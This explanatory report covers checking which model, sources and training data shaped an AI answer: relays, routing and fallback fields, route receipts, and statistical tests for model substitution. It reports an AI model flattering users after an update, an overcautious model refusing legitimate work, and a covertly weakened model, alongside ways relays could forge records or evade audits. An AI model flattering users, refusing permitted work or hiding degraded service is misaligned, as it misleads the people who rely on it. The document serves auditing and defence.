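# Verifying which model, sources and training data shaped an AI answer

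## What shapes an AI answer, and what it means to prove it

An AI system's answer depends on the model that produced it, any outside material the model received with the question, and the data the model was trained on. Together these make up the answer's provenance. Users see only the text, perhaps with a model name and some links, and must trust the service's operator about the rest. Verifying provenance means replacing some of that trust with evidence that an outsider can check.

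Engineers have long tracked the provenance of other digital goods. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, draws on several systems for doing so: W3C PROV, a web standard for recording which people and processes produced a piece of data; in-toto, which ties the steps of building a program to signatures; and C2PA, which attaches signed statements of origin to images and other media. These systems fit AI answers badly. An answer may pass through several companies' services, and *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the design of the model itself provides no link from an output back to the training data behind it. Watermarks and content labels mostly show whether AI made something, not what shaped it.

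### The path of one request

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer asks its purchasing agent to recommend a new supplier of pumps. An agent is a language model with tools it can call, in this case a web browser. The agent's software runs on a hosting firm's servers and reaches the model through a relay, an intermediary that forwards requests to model providers. The agent reads one supplier's product page and a trade magazine's comparison of pumps, then recommends that supplier. Before signing a contract, the company asks which model answered, what it read and what training data influenced the advice.

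The request starts on the host, the machine that runs the agent's software. That software combines the employee's question, the agent's standing instructions and a list of permitted tools into a message for the model. Whoever controls the host controls all of this, so *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) treats the host as the main adversary. Its operator can swap the model, alter the input, fabricate the output, or run the agent several times and pass on only the answer they prefer. The paper cites developers who have already impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

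The host sends the message to the relay over TLS (transport layer security), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. TLS encrypts the connection between two machines and lets the one that opened it check whose server it has reached. But the relay is one of those two machines. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes, it ends the host's TLS session and opens a separate one to the provider. In between, it holds the whole message as readable text, without having to break any encryption. TLS therefore protects each connection, but not the whole path from host to provider. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Rewriting the Response Path* that the user has authorised the relay to read the traffic, and that nothing in the arrangement prevents a relay that can read the traffic from also rewriting it.

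A relay can therefore change the instructions, pick another model or edit the answer, and then fill in whatever model name the customer expects. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 relays, notes that customers usually cannot inspect what a relay sends onward. A request may also pass through more than one relay. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) cites measurements of 39 resellers in which shared access to stored prompts further up the chain exposed hidden dependencies. A customer who gets a bad response from such a chain may be able to tell that something went wrong but not where.

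At the provider, and sometimes earlier at the relay, software called a model router chooses which model answers the request. The model can be misreported here without any bad intent. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) reviews the documentation of several large platforms and finds ordinary features that change what a customer gets without changing the label. A model name may be an alias that the provider points to a new version when one comes out. A fallback may switch the request to another model when the requested one is busy, unavailable or blocked. The provider may also vary how much computation the model spends on the question. An investigator therefore needs to know more than the model's name, because even a correct name may not be specific enough to reproduce the answer.

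Next the model runs. Its weights, often many billions of numbers set during training, determine how it turns input into output. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. These probabilities carry more information than the finished text, but many services do not disclose them. Because of the randomness, the same weights can give different answers to the same question, so one surprising recommendation does not show that the provider changed the model. A provider could still save money by running a smaller model, or an altered copy of the right one, under the advertised name. This is called model substitution, and a relay can do it too.

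To read a web page, the model requests a tool call, and the agent's software carries it out and returns the result, as *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) explains. Only the host can therefore tell the company what the agent read, and the model would process an altered page like any other input. The website's operator can also deceive, by showing automated visitors a different page from the one people see, changing the page afterwards, or hiding instructions in it (indirect prompt injection).

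Grigor and colleagues represent such a run as an execution trace, a sequence of steps *(y, T)*, where *y* is the text the model produced and *T* is the set of tool calls at that step, each with the tool's name, input and result. If the purchasing agent fetches its pages one at a time, the trace has three steps: a request for the product page, a request for the magazine's comparison, and the recommendation. Each step passes separately through the relay and router, so the same model may not have served all three, and the company's question about "the model" may have more than one correct answer.

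This trace does not include training, which took place before the request, so even a perfect log of the run would not answer the company's third question. Developers also often conceal the training data, partly to protect their know-how.

### Identity, authenticity and influence

People who ask where an AI answer came from tend to conflate three claims: that a particular model ran (identity), that a text came from a particular source (authenticity), and that the text changed the answer (influence). Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

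Conclusive proof of the model's identity would tell the company which weights ran, but not whether the product page in the prompt was the supplier's real page or something the host made up. It also wouldn't show how the model had been configured. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates the model, meaning its weights, architecture and training, from the agent that someone configures around it with instructions and tools. Two deployments of the same weights count as the same model but may behave quite differently. For example, an instruction to prefer suppliers who pay a commission would not change the model's identity.

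Whether a source is authentic is also a separate question from whether it influenced the answer. The magazine's comparison may have reached the model exactly as published and made no difference, because the model would have named the same supplier from its training alone. A forged product page could instead have determined the answer.

Whether a page influenced an answer depends on what the model would have done without it. This can be tested by removing the page, asking again, and seeing whether the answer changes. Token probabilities allow a finer test. Removing the magazine's comparison might cut the probability of the supplier's name from 90% to 55%, a large effect, even though the model still names the same supplier.

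A model can correctly cite a document that had almost no effect on its answer, although readers treat citations as evidence of influence. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) tested a small language model on 7,405 questions that each required combining several documents. The model's citations scored 71.55% on average against the documents that contained the answer, but only 53.53% of its answers were right, so good citations did not reliably come with correct answers. In one worked example, the citations passed this check, but removing one of the cited documents barely affected the output, while seven uncited documents did affect it. The count of seven means little because the method sets its threshold so that about half of all documents count as influential. The finding about the cited document is more solid, but one example is not enough to tell how often this happens. According to *Bolt-on,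 Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), a model's own account of where its answer came from also carries no guarantee and is often wrong.

A fourth claim is that the answer is true, or safe to act on, and none of the other three establishes it. A genuine page from the supplier can state a false delivery time, and the advertised model can draw a foolish conclusion from an accurate page. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposal for signing model responses, lists truth among the things that a valid signature does not prove, along with the absence of hidden prompts and the use of particular weights. To find out whether the pumps will arrive on time, the company has to check with someone who knows. Provenance can help it trace a false delivery time to the supplier, the host or the model, and so decide whom to hold responsible.

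### The building blocks of proof

A handful of cryptographic tools recur in almost every method for proving any of this.

A hash is a short string that a fixed public procedure computes from data of any length. Changing one comma on the product page produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second page with the same hash. A hash can therefore serve as a commitment, a published value that fixes hidden data. The host could publish the hash of the product page today and reveal the page in a year, and anyone could then recompute the hash to check that the page had not changed. If the hidden data is easy to guess, say one of ten model names, the committing party adds a long random number before hashing, because an outsider could otherwise hash all ten names and find the match.

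A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. An attestation is a signed message stating that a named program, machine or party did something. In Guan's design, the provider hashes the request and the response separately, then signs the two hashes together. The customer can include a nonce, a fresh random number, in the request, which makes it possible to detect an old signed answer passed off as new.

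A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. A provider could commit to its weights and then prove, without revealing them, that running them on this prompt produced this recommendation. A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware for a similar purpose. It is an isolated area of a processor, built to keep out even the machine's owner, and it can issue a signed report of which software it loaded. Anyone relying on that report has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's resistance to attack, instead of the operator.

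Signatures and TLS rely on mathematics that looked safer a few weeks ago. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithms, describes no immediate threat to the public, and exempts the newer post-quantum standards from the US standards institute NIST. Three days earlier, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) interpreted a related warning from the US National Security Agency as referring to 256-bit elliptic curves, which underlie two very common kinds of signature, P-256 and Ed25519. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, reaches a similar view of P-256, partly because the makers of Chrome and Firefox have announced that they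 are moving away from it.

This is inferred from official hints, and only a small circle knows what resources an attack would take. But it matters for AI provenance because Guan's design requires Ed25519, and the sample configuration in *VET Your Agent* contains a P-256 key. Anyone who could derive such a private key could also forge backdated records. The designs can still work with a different signature scheme. Valsorda recommends the post-quantum standard ML-DSA, with RSA-3072 or P-384 as stopgaps. Keys inside hardware are harder to replace because, according to Garrett, most security chips more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and RSA-2048.

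### Who might lie

Every proof assumes that somebody is honest. The useful evidence is whatever the suspected party could not have produced alone.

| Who might lie | What they could misreport to the company | Evidence that does not rest on their word |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Which model ran; what data trained it | Tests of the answers from outside; a zero-knowledge proof or TEE report about the computation |
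| Relay | Which model it called; what the request and answer contained | The provider's signature over both |
| Host running the agent | What the agent read; how many times it ran | Records that the website or an independent witness signed |
| Website operator | What the page showed, to whom and when | Copies that independent parties made at the time |

A provider's signature protects against a dishonest relay, which does not hold the provider's key, but not against a dishonest provider, which can sign a false statement as easily as a true one. Wu and colleagues assume that the customer is honest and the relay may not be. Grigor and colleagues assume that the model provider and the websites behave as advertised and that only the host cheats, so their proofs would not expose a provider that quietly served a cheaper model. Someone who receives a proof should first check which parties it assumes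 are honest, because a sound proof that covers the wrong party is easy to mistake for a general guarantee.

The host sat at one end of the TLS connection to each website and held the session's keys, so it could have invented a transcript that looks exactly like a real one. An independent witness to the connection prevents this, but Grigor and colleagues concede that a host can still delay genuine answers or choose which ones to show. If the supplier signs its own product page, the company can prove that the supplier published the delivery time, but the supplier may still have lied about it.

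The company has to get all its evidence about training data from the developer, which chose the data, ran the training and keeps the files. A commitment to the data set, published when training ended, would at least stop the developer from changing its account of the data later, but it could not show that the account was complete.

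## Recording which model answered a request

The easiest evidence to get about a model's identity is the record that the provider returns with the answer, which usually includes a model name. If the purchasing agent's host stored that name with every request, the company could look up which model had recommended the pump supplier. But there is often something else that changed the answer and that the name doesn't include.

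### What a model name leaves out

As Schmalbach notes, Google's "latest" names for its Gemini models are aliases. Google gives notice before it moves an alias to a new release, and advises most production applications to request a fixed version instead. Even a small update can change how a model behaves. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users noticed that the model, still under the same label, had started to flatter them.

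The service tier, the class of capacity a customer pays for, can also change between request and answer. OpenAI sells a faster Priority tier, but if a customer's traffic rises too quickly, OpenAI may serve some requests at the standard tier and bill them at the standard rate. The response then includes the name of the tier used. Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model works on a problem before it answers, can vary under the same model name too.

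Automatic routing may choose the model for the customer. Amazon's Bedrock service can predict how well each model in a family would answer a prompt, then pick one based on quality and cost. Microsoft's Foundry has a similar router, and Microsoft warns in its documentation that the smallest model in the pool limits how much text the router can reliably accept. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, can try another model when the first is down, is overloaded or refuses to answer. It returns the name of the model that answered and charges that model's price.

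### Switches at OpenAI and Anthropic

Automatic routing reached a mass audience in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a combination of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. The router broke down for part of the first day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable, and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had dropped the router for users of the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, who now got the fast model unless they asked for reasoning.

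In September 2025 OpenAI also began routing sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to models it considered better suited to them, even if the user had picked another model. After subscribers complained, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, said that switching happened message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. This is weak disclosure, because users have to suspect a switch before they think to ask.

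In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors sent suspicious traffic, including some legitimate work, to the less capable GPT-5.2. The company expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. At first, only an early test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice of the switch, with other clients due to follow within days. The request logs of the API, the interface through which other software calls the model, named the model that responded, so programmers whose client showed no notice could find out only by checking those logs.

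Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for misuse. If they flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (harvesting a model's abilities to train a competitor), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic promised to tell users each time the model switched, and reported that switches happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The filters were so broad that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch in a test described in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

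A further restriction, on help with building frontier language models, caused an outcry. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage from the system card, the safety document published with the model. It disclosed that users would not see this restriction and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Anthropic would instead weaken Fable 5 itself, by methods such as altering the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction) or making a small trained adjustment to its weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, also reports that only this restriction was hidden, while the cybersecurity and biology limits were visible. The system card contradicts Engadget's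 *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, which reports that the hidden restriction switched users to a lesser model and that Anthropic had left it out of its documentation.

Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June. It explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and ship sooner. It called choosing hidden safeguards the wrong trade-off and apologised, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). From that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The 11 June changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the same change. A later passage confirms that the first version had modified the model's capabilities while it ran, so Anthropic changed how the safeguard worked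 as well as making it visible.

The abandoned version would have made record-keeping harder, because a log entry naming Fable 5 would have been correct even though the customer had not received the Fable 5 it had tested. After the change, the customer can at least see the switch from the name of the serving model.

Fallback can distort measurements made under one model's name even when it is visible. Anthropic offers Fable 5's weights to vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Anthropic reports 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% by itself, completed the 20.9% of Fable 5 trials that hit a safety refusal, so the 84.3% is a combined score for both models. That fallback rate was several times the average Anthropic gave for ordinary sessions, so customers can't assume that average applies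 to their own work.

### Reading a fallback response

In Anthropic's apps, model switching is on by default, and users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Software that calls the API gets a refusal instead, unless the developer adds a `fallbacks` setting to the request.

Suppose the purchasing agent requests Claude Fable 5 and allows fallback to Opus 4.8. It fetches the supplier's product page, which includes a bulletin about a security hole in the pump's controller. When the agent sends the page to the model and asks what to do next, a classifier flags the request because of the bulletin. Opus 4.8 takes over and requests the trade magazine's comparison. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that such checks also cover web results and files, though it describes a later model.

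Anthropic's current documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, describes the response a host receives when a request to `claude-fable-5` falls back to `claude-opus-4-8`. The response's `model` field contains `claude-opus-4-8`, the model that produced the returned message. The response has no dedicated field for the requested model, so the host should store its own request, which includes it.

The response's content begins with a fallback block, which marks where one model took over from another. Its `from` entry repeats the model name the customer sent, and its `to` entry holds the exact identifier of the model that continued. A newer entry, `trigger`, gives the category of the refusal, which is `cyber` here.

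`usage.iterations` lists every attempt. In Anthropic's example, Fable 5 has a `message` entry with 535 input tokens and no output, and Opus 4.8 has a `fallback_message` entry with 412 input tokens and 264 output tokens. The token totals elsewhere in the response cover only the successful attempt, so a log that keeps only those totals has no record of the refusal.

The agent now sends the magazine's comparison and gets its recommendation. This time the API may skip Fable 5. For about an hour after a fallback, the API can send later requests in the conversation directly to the model that served it, which avoids paying for an attempt that would probably fail again. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. When this happens, no model declines the new request, so the response contains no fallback block.

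| What happened | `model` | Fallback block | `usage.iterations` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 answered | Fable 5 | None | No `fallback_message` entry |
| Fable 5 declined and Opus 4.8 answered | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 | `message` for Fable 5, `fallback_message` for Opus 4.8 |
| The API sent a later turn straight to Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | None | `fallback_message` for Opus 4.8 only |

A host that looked only for fallback blocks would credit the recommendation, the one answer the company cares about, to Fable 5. Anthropic's launch guide for developers, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), therefore recommended `usage.iterations` as the reliable check. The current documentation still describes sticky turns in the same way, but its sample code also checks that `stop_reason`, the field for why the output ended, isn't `refusal`. The launch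 guide's code lacked this second check, which is needed because the last model gets a `fallback_message` entry even when every model declines.

The `model` field also identifies the serving model on a sticky turn, but it can be misleading when the answer is streamed. If a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through, the opening message has already listed Fable 5 as the model, and Opus 4.8 then continues from the partial text. Software that saves the model name from the start of the stream therefore records only Fable 5. The final `usage.iterations` list contains both models.

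An agent needs such a record for every model call. The `fallbacks` setting does not carry over to calls that a tool makes on its own, and Bricken and colleagues warn that when one of several agents falls back, the others stay on the original model. Outside evaluators can track these switches with Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). UK AISI's *Fallbacks* says that Inspect stores the requested and serving models for each call, then counts the switches across a whole test, including those by sub-agents. Inspect records a sticky turn as a fallback with an empty list of handovers. *Fallbacks* also says that once a fallback has answered, the API doesn't report why the first model declined, but Anthropic's documentation now lists that reason under `trigger`. Keeping the raw response as well as a summary protects against this kind of mismatch.

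### Route receipts

Anthropic's fields work only for its own service, and other providers record different facts under different names. In May 2026 Schmalbach proposed a common format called the route receipt, a short record of how the service handled the request, attached to each answer. The proposal included a survey of public documentation for eight platforms and serving stacks as of 29 April 2026.

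| Platform | Facts about the route that it exposes | What the survey found missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Service tier, web searches, citations, data-location settings | The version behind an alias; a broad fallback record |
| Anthropic API | Service tier, web searches, citations, usage counts | The resolved version in general; the full fallback path |
| Amazon Bedrock | Service tier; the model its router chose | A trace of tool searches; the region for each request |
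| Google Vertex AI and Gemini | Stable and "latest" names, thinking budget, routing settings | The route that served the request |
| Microsoft Foundry | Notices about model versions; router modes | A route record for each answer |
| OpenRouter | Routing and fallback settings; the model used after a fallback | A trace of tool searches; a single combined receipt |
| vLLM and SGLang (software for running models on one's own servers) | Settings and logs or metrics, visible to the operator | A portable receipt for each answer |

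None of the eight offered a complete receipt that a customer could pass on. Schmalbach surveyed the documentation but did not measure how often aliases moved or fallbacks occurred. The Anthropic row is out of date, because `usage.iterations` now fills much of the gap for customers who opt in to fallback.

A receipt has ten required fields. Four identify the format, the receipt, the request and the time. The other six cover the type of model name (fixed, moving alias, router or unknown), any fallback, any safety intervention, the class of region that processed the request, whether the answer was complete, and any redactions. Optional fields cover the requested and resolved models, service tier, reasoning effort, tools, any shortening of the input, the chain of providers and how long to keep the record.

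The proposal lets providers hide a field from some readers if the receipt lists the redaction and gives a reason, such as privacy, security or trade secrecy. An ordinary user might see only "fallback occurred", while a developer might also see the model's name and an auditor might see the full record. Receipts omit hidden reasoning, routing formulas and details that would help someone evade a safety filter. Schmalbach also wants receipts to record what did not happen, since an entry such as "no fallback" lets an investigator rule out one explanation.

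Schmalbach gives the example of a fictional legal software firm whose contract summary leaves out an important exception. The receipt rules out a fallback or a lower service tier. It also shows that the firm had tested a version from 2 March, but the alias now points to one from 18 April. The firm must still find out whether the newer version caused the error, but it has far fewer possibilities to check.

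For the purchasing agent's final recommendation, a receipt might look like this:

```json
{
  "schema_version": "route-receipt.v0.1",
  "receipt_id": "receipt-pumps-3",
  "request_id": "request-pumps-3",
  "served_at": "2026-12-01T10:42:07Z",
  "requested_model": "claude-fable-5",
  "resolved_model": "claude-opus-4-8",
  "model_identifier_type": "fixed",
  "effort": { "requested": "high", "effective_status": "completed" },
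  "tools": { "used": [] },
  "context": { "input_truncated": "false" },
  "fallback": {
    "status": "occurred",
    "from": "claude-fable-5",
    "to": "claude-opus-4-8",
    "reason": "policy"
  },
  "safety": { "status": "none" },
  "region_class": "redacted",
  "completion_status": "complete",
  "redactions": [
    { "field": "region_class", "reason": "contractual", "visible_to": ["auditor"] }
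  ]
}
```

The receipt shows that Opus 4.8 wrote the recommendation, although the agent had requested Fable 5, which answers the company's first question. The tool list is empty because the host, not the provider, fetched the web pages, so the company can't use the receipt to confirm what those pages contained.

Filling it in also exposes some gaps in the format. The classifier intervened on the previous call, so "none" is the accurate safety status for this one, and "policy" is only the nearest permitted reason for the switch. The format has no standard field for linking to the earlier receipt, which contains the explanation. The list of roles in the provider chain has no entry for a relay that only forwards requests. The fields for the requested and resolved models are optional, and five of the ten required fields, including those for fallback and safety, accept "unknown". A provider could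 therefore issue a valid receipt that names no model and reveals almost nothing. A customer that wants useful receipts should specify in its contract which fields the provider must fill in.

### Honest records and false ones

A receipt like this helps when everyone is honest but the system is complicated. It can reveal an alias that now points to a different model, an unexpected fallback, or a wrong model name in a log. But relying on it still means trusting whoever issued it and whoever passed it on.

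The relay could delete the fallback block from the second response, remove the `fallback_message` entries and write `claude-fable-5` in the `model` field. The host would then store a consistent record that credits Fable 5 with answers it never gave. A provider's signature could expose these edits, but not a false statement by the provider itself.

A correct model name can also hide a change in how the model behaves. Customers learned of the first Fable 5 restriction because Anthropic had disclosed it in a 319-page document. Suspicion returned in November 2026, when Anthropic had to deny that it trained Claude to sabotage users' work. According to *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026), the company said it had removed the undisclosed safeguards in June and attributed some recent reports to an overcautious model. Stored model names can't settle such a dispute,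 because an overcautious model and a deliberately weakened one could have the same name. A false receipt may help a customer hold its issuer to account, but only if the customer can show it is false using evidence the issuer did not write, starting with how the model behaves.

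## Testing a model's identity from its answers alone

A customer can test a relay by sending the same questions to it and to the official service, then checking whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. A relay can put any model name in a response, but it's harder to make a cheap model answer like an expensive one. The test doesn't need the relay's cooperation, which matters because customers have few other options. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined 50 defences for AI services and found that customers can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider on their own.

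The pump buyer could test the relay that its purchasing agent uses. The test would show how the relay performed that day, but not which model wrote an earlier recommendation, although a relay that failed badly would give the company reason to doubt its older records too.

### How to run a test

1. Collect reference answers from a source that serves the right model. For Claude Fable 5 this means Anthropic's own API, with fallback turned off. For a model with published weights, the company can run its own copy.
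2. Choose the probes, meaning the questions to send. Good probes get stable answers from the real model and different answers from likely substitutes. They should also look like ordinary traffic, because a relay that recognises a test can send those requests to the real model.
3. Send the probes to both endpoints, the addresses where the two services accept requests. Use the same settings at about the same time, and keep the raw responses.
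4. Apply a statistical test chosen in advance. Its p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two endpoints behaved identically. Auditors commonly flag an endpoint when the p-value is below 0.05, a rule that wrongly flags an honest relay about once in 20 tests.
5. Repeat the test later with fresh reference answers, since relays change suppliers and providers update models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, advise researchers to run a few probes every day or every few thousand requests.

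Reference answers from Anthropic's API can expose a relay that substitutes another model, but they can't expose Anthropic doing the same, because comparing a provider with itself only reveals changes over time. Many customers use relays because the official service isn't sold where they live, so they would need someone elsewhere to collect the reference answers. With Fable 5, probes about biology or security could trigger a fallback and make an honest relay look dishonest.

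### Comparing whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the audit as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. Because a model may answer one prompt in many ways, the auditor can't just look for identical text. The test instead compares how similar the answers are within each set with how similar they are between the sets:

```
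MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]
```

Here *x* and *x′* are answers from the relay, *y* and *y′* are reference answers, *E* means the average, and *k* measures the similarity of two answers. A simple choice for *k* is the number of positions where both answers have the same token. If the distributions are the same, the result (the squared maximum mean discrepancy) should be close to zero. To get a p-value, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much as the real ones. The method needs only text from both endpoints, but they must use the same settings.

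*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires more access, because the auditor must run an authentic copy of the model. The auditor uses this copy to score each API answer by how likely its words are, then ranks that score among the scores of answers the copy generated itself. If the API serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly, while a substitute's ranks would cluster.

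This test uses ordinary-looking prompts, so a provider would find it hard to spot. It also helps catch a provider that secretly compresses an open model, because the reference doesn't come from that provider. But it can't be used for Claude or GPT-6, whose weights are not public. Its inventors did not test it against a provider who knew the method and could send prompts that looked like tests to the real model.

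### Fingerprints

An auditor can test which known model an endpoint most resembles, instead of whether two endpoints differ. *LLMmap* (2024) introduced a set of questions designed to bring out differences between models, and a machine learning system that identifies a model from its answers. In the version that *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reproduced, the auditor sends eight fixed questions. Software converts each question and answer into a list of numbers, combines these lists into one fingerprint of 384 numbers, and finds the closest fingerprint in a library. The method needs no access to the model's weights, but the library must include the right model. When the task was to identify the parent of a modified model, LLMmap ranked the right parent first in only 5 of 22 cases.

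Much shorter answers can also identify a model. When asked to pick a random number or colour, language models give some answers more often than others, and the most frequent answers vary between models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) used this to fingerprint 165 models from single-token answers in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Collecting them took about 326,000 requests and cost less than $35. With all its probes, the method had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, it wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine matches and wrongly accepted 7.3% of false ones. With about 120 requests, the rate was 10.6%, which is good enough for a cheap first check but not for an accusation. IRIS, the method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), also relies on patterns in models' random answers.

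Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) based a formal test on such habits in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* They collected 1,000 reference answers to each of five multiple-choice prompts, two in Chinese and three in English. An audit sends each prompt to the relay 50 times. Suppose the official model picks blue 700 times and green 300 times, while the relay picks blue only 20 times out of 50. If both had the same habits, the relay would be expected to pick blue about 34 times. Pearson's chi-squared statistic adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all four counts, which gives 19.9 here. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 audits.

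The method then combines the p-values *p* from the *J* probes:

```
T = (1/J) × Σ tan[π(0.5 − p)]
combined p-value = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π
```

This formula gives most weight to the probes with the strongest evidence. The software raises any p-value below 0.0001 to that figure. If the colour question has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four have p-values of 0.5, the combined value is 0.0005, far below 0.05. A relay that recognised four of the five probes could therefore still fail.

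Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another, including pairs from the same family. For the four models whose costs they analysed, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. The reusable reference answers cost at most $0.96 and an audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, so a company could afford to test its relay every day.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

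*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's identity with questions that one model answers the same way each time and others answer differently. These fall between questions that every capable model can answer, such as the capital of France, and questions that no model can answer reliably, such as the attendance at an obscure village fair. The answers don't have to be right, because a mistake that a model always repeats identifies it just as well.

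The auditor first asks the official model to propose obscure facts with numerical answers, then asks about each one again under varied instructions and settings, and keeps only the questions the model answers consistently. The auditor asks the official model these questions once more to measure how often it disagrees with its earlier answers, then calculates *p₀*, a cautious upper limit (99% confidence) on that disagreement rate. Finally, the auditor asks the relay the same questions. If *k* of the relay's *n* valid answers disagree with the stored ones, the p-value is the probability of at least *k* disagreements in *n* tries when each try has probability *p₀* of disagreeing.

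In a check with four models, each model's answers to these questions matched its own stored answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models' answers matched them 44% to 79% of the time. On common facts, other models' answers matched 78% to 96% of the time, which made the models hard to tell apart.

Among 16 models, the test detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a lower price class, and raised no false alarms in 16 cases without a substitution. Checking a relay that offered GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. Fang and colleagues then compared methods on endpoints set up as a commercial service might set them up, with role instructions, different temperatures (the setting for randomness) or extra reference documents. The table covers five models under six such configurations.

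| Method | False alarms on the right model | Substitutions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-of-knowledge questions | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| IRIS | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |
| LLMmap | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| Model equality testing | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

Model equality testing caught every substitution, but it also flagged nearly every endpoint serving the advertised model, so under these conditions a flag was almost no evidence of substitution. The comparison favours the winning method, because that method's inventors ran it and had designed their questions to withstand this kind of variation. Still, the rival methods' false alarms are a serious warning for anyone testing a relay whose settings they can't see.

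### Compressed copies

A provider can save money without changing models by quantising the weights, which means storing each number with fewer digits. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether outsiders could detect this. They trained text classifiers to separate the answers of four open models from those of their quantised copies, with 10,000 training examples for each version. Accuracy was between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing. The same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart.

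Asking a model what it was didn't reliably identify it. The answers usually gave the model's family and developer, but didn't reliably give its size or whether it was quantised. A hidden instruction to claim to be Llama, Meta's model, often changed even the family name. Quantisation barely changed scores on standard benchmarks. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its quantised copy scored 77.84%.

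Model equality testing had some success detecting a quantised copy of a larger model when the copy supplied every answer. When the copy supplied only 20% of the answers, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, which is its false alarm rate. With smaller models, the test rarely worked even when the copy supplied every answer.

Small changes to a model's weights also affect its token probabilities. Cai and colleagues therefore compared the logarithms of these probabilities (log-probabilities) for the same weights on different software and Nvidia chips, and found that the values differed. Providers' techniques for handling many requests at once can add further variation. Even with randomness turned off, commercial services never exactly reproduced the researchers' local output in 100 prompts. The researchers called log-probabilities the strongest software signal but not accurate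 enough to establish a model's identity conclusively. An auditor also needs the real weights for comparison.

These results are consistent with the near-perfect scores of the newer fingerprints, because Miao and colleagues replaced one model with a different one, whereas a quantised copy has almost the same weights and so tends to answer in almost the same way. A company that buys an expensive model through a relay can hope to detect a swap for a budget model, but a cheap test is unlikely to detect mild compression.

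### When the relay swaps only some requests

A relay can also make the substitution harder to detect, while keeping part of the savings, by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. Suppose the real model answers 90% of the probes correctly and the substitute answers 50%. If the relay swaps a share *s* of requests at random, its expected score is *p₁* = 0.9 − 0.4*s*. Swapping a quarter of requests lowers the expected score to 80%, and swapping one in twenty lowers it only to 88%.

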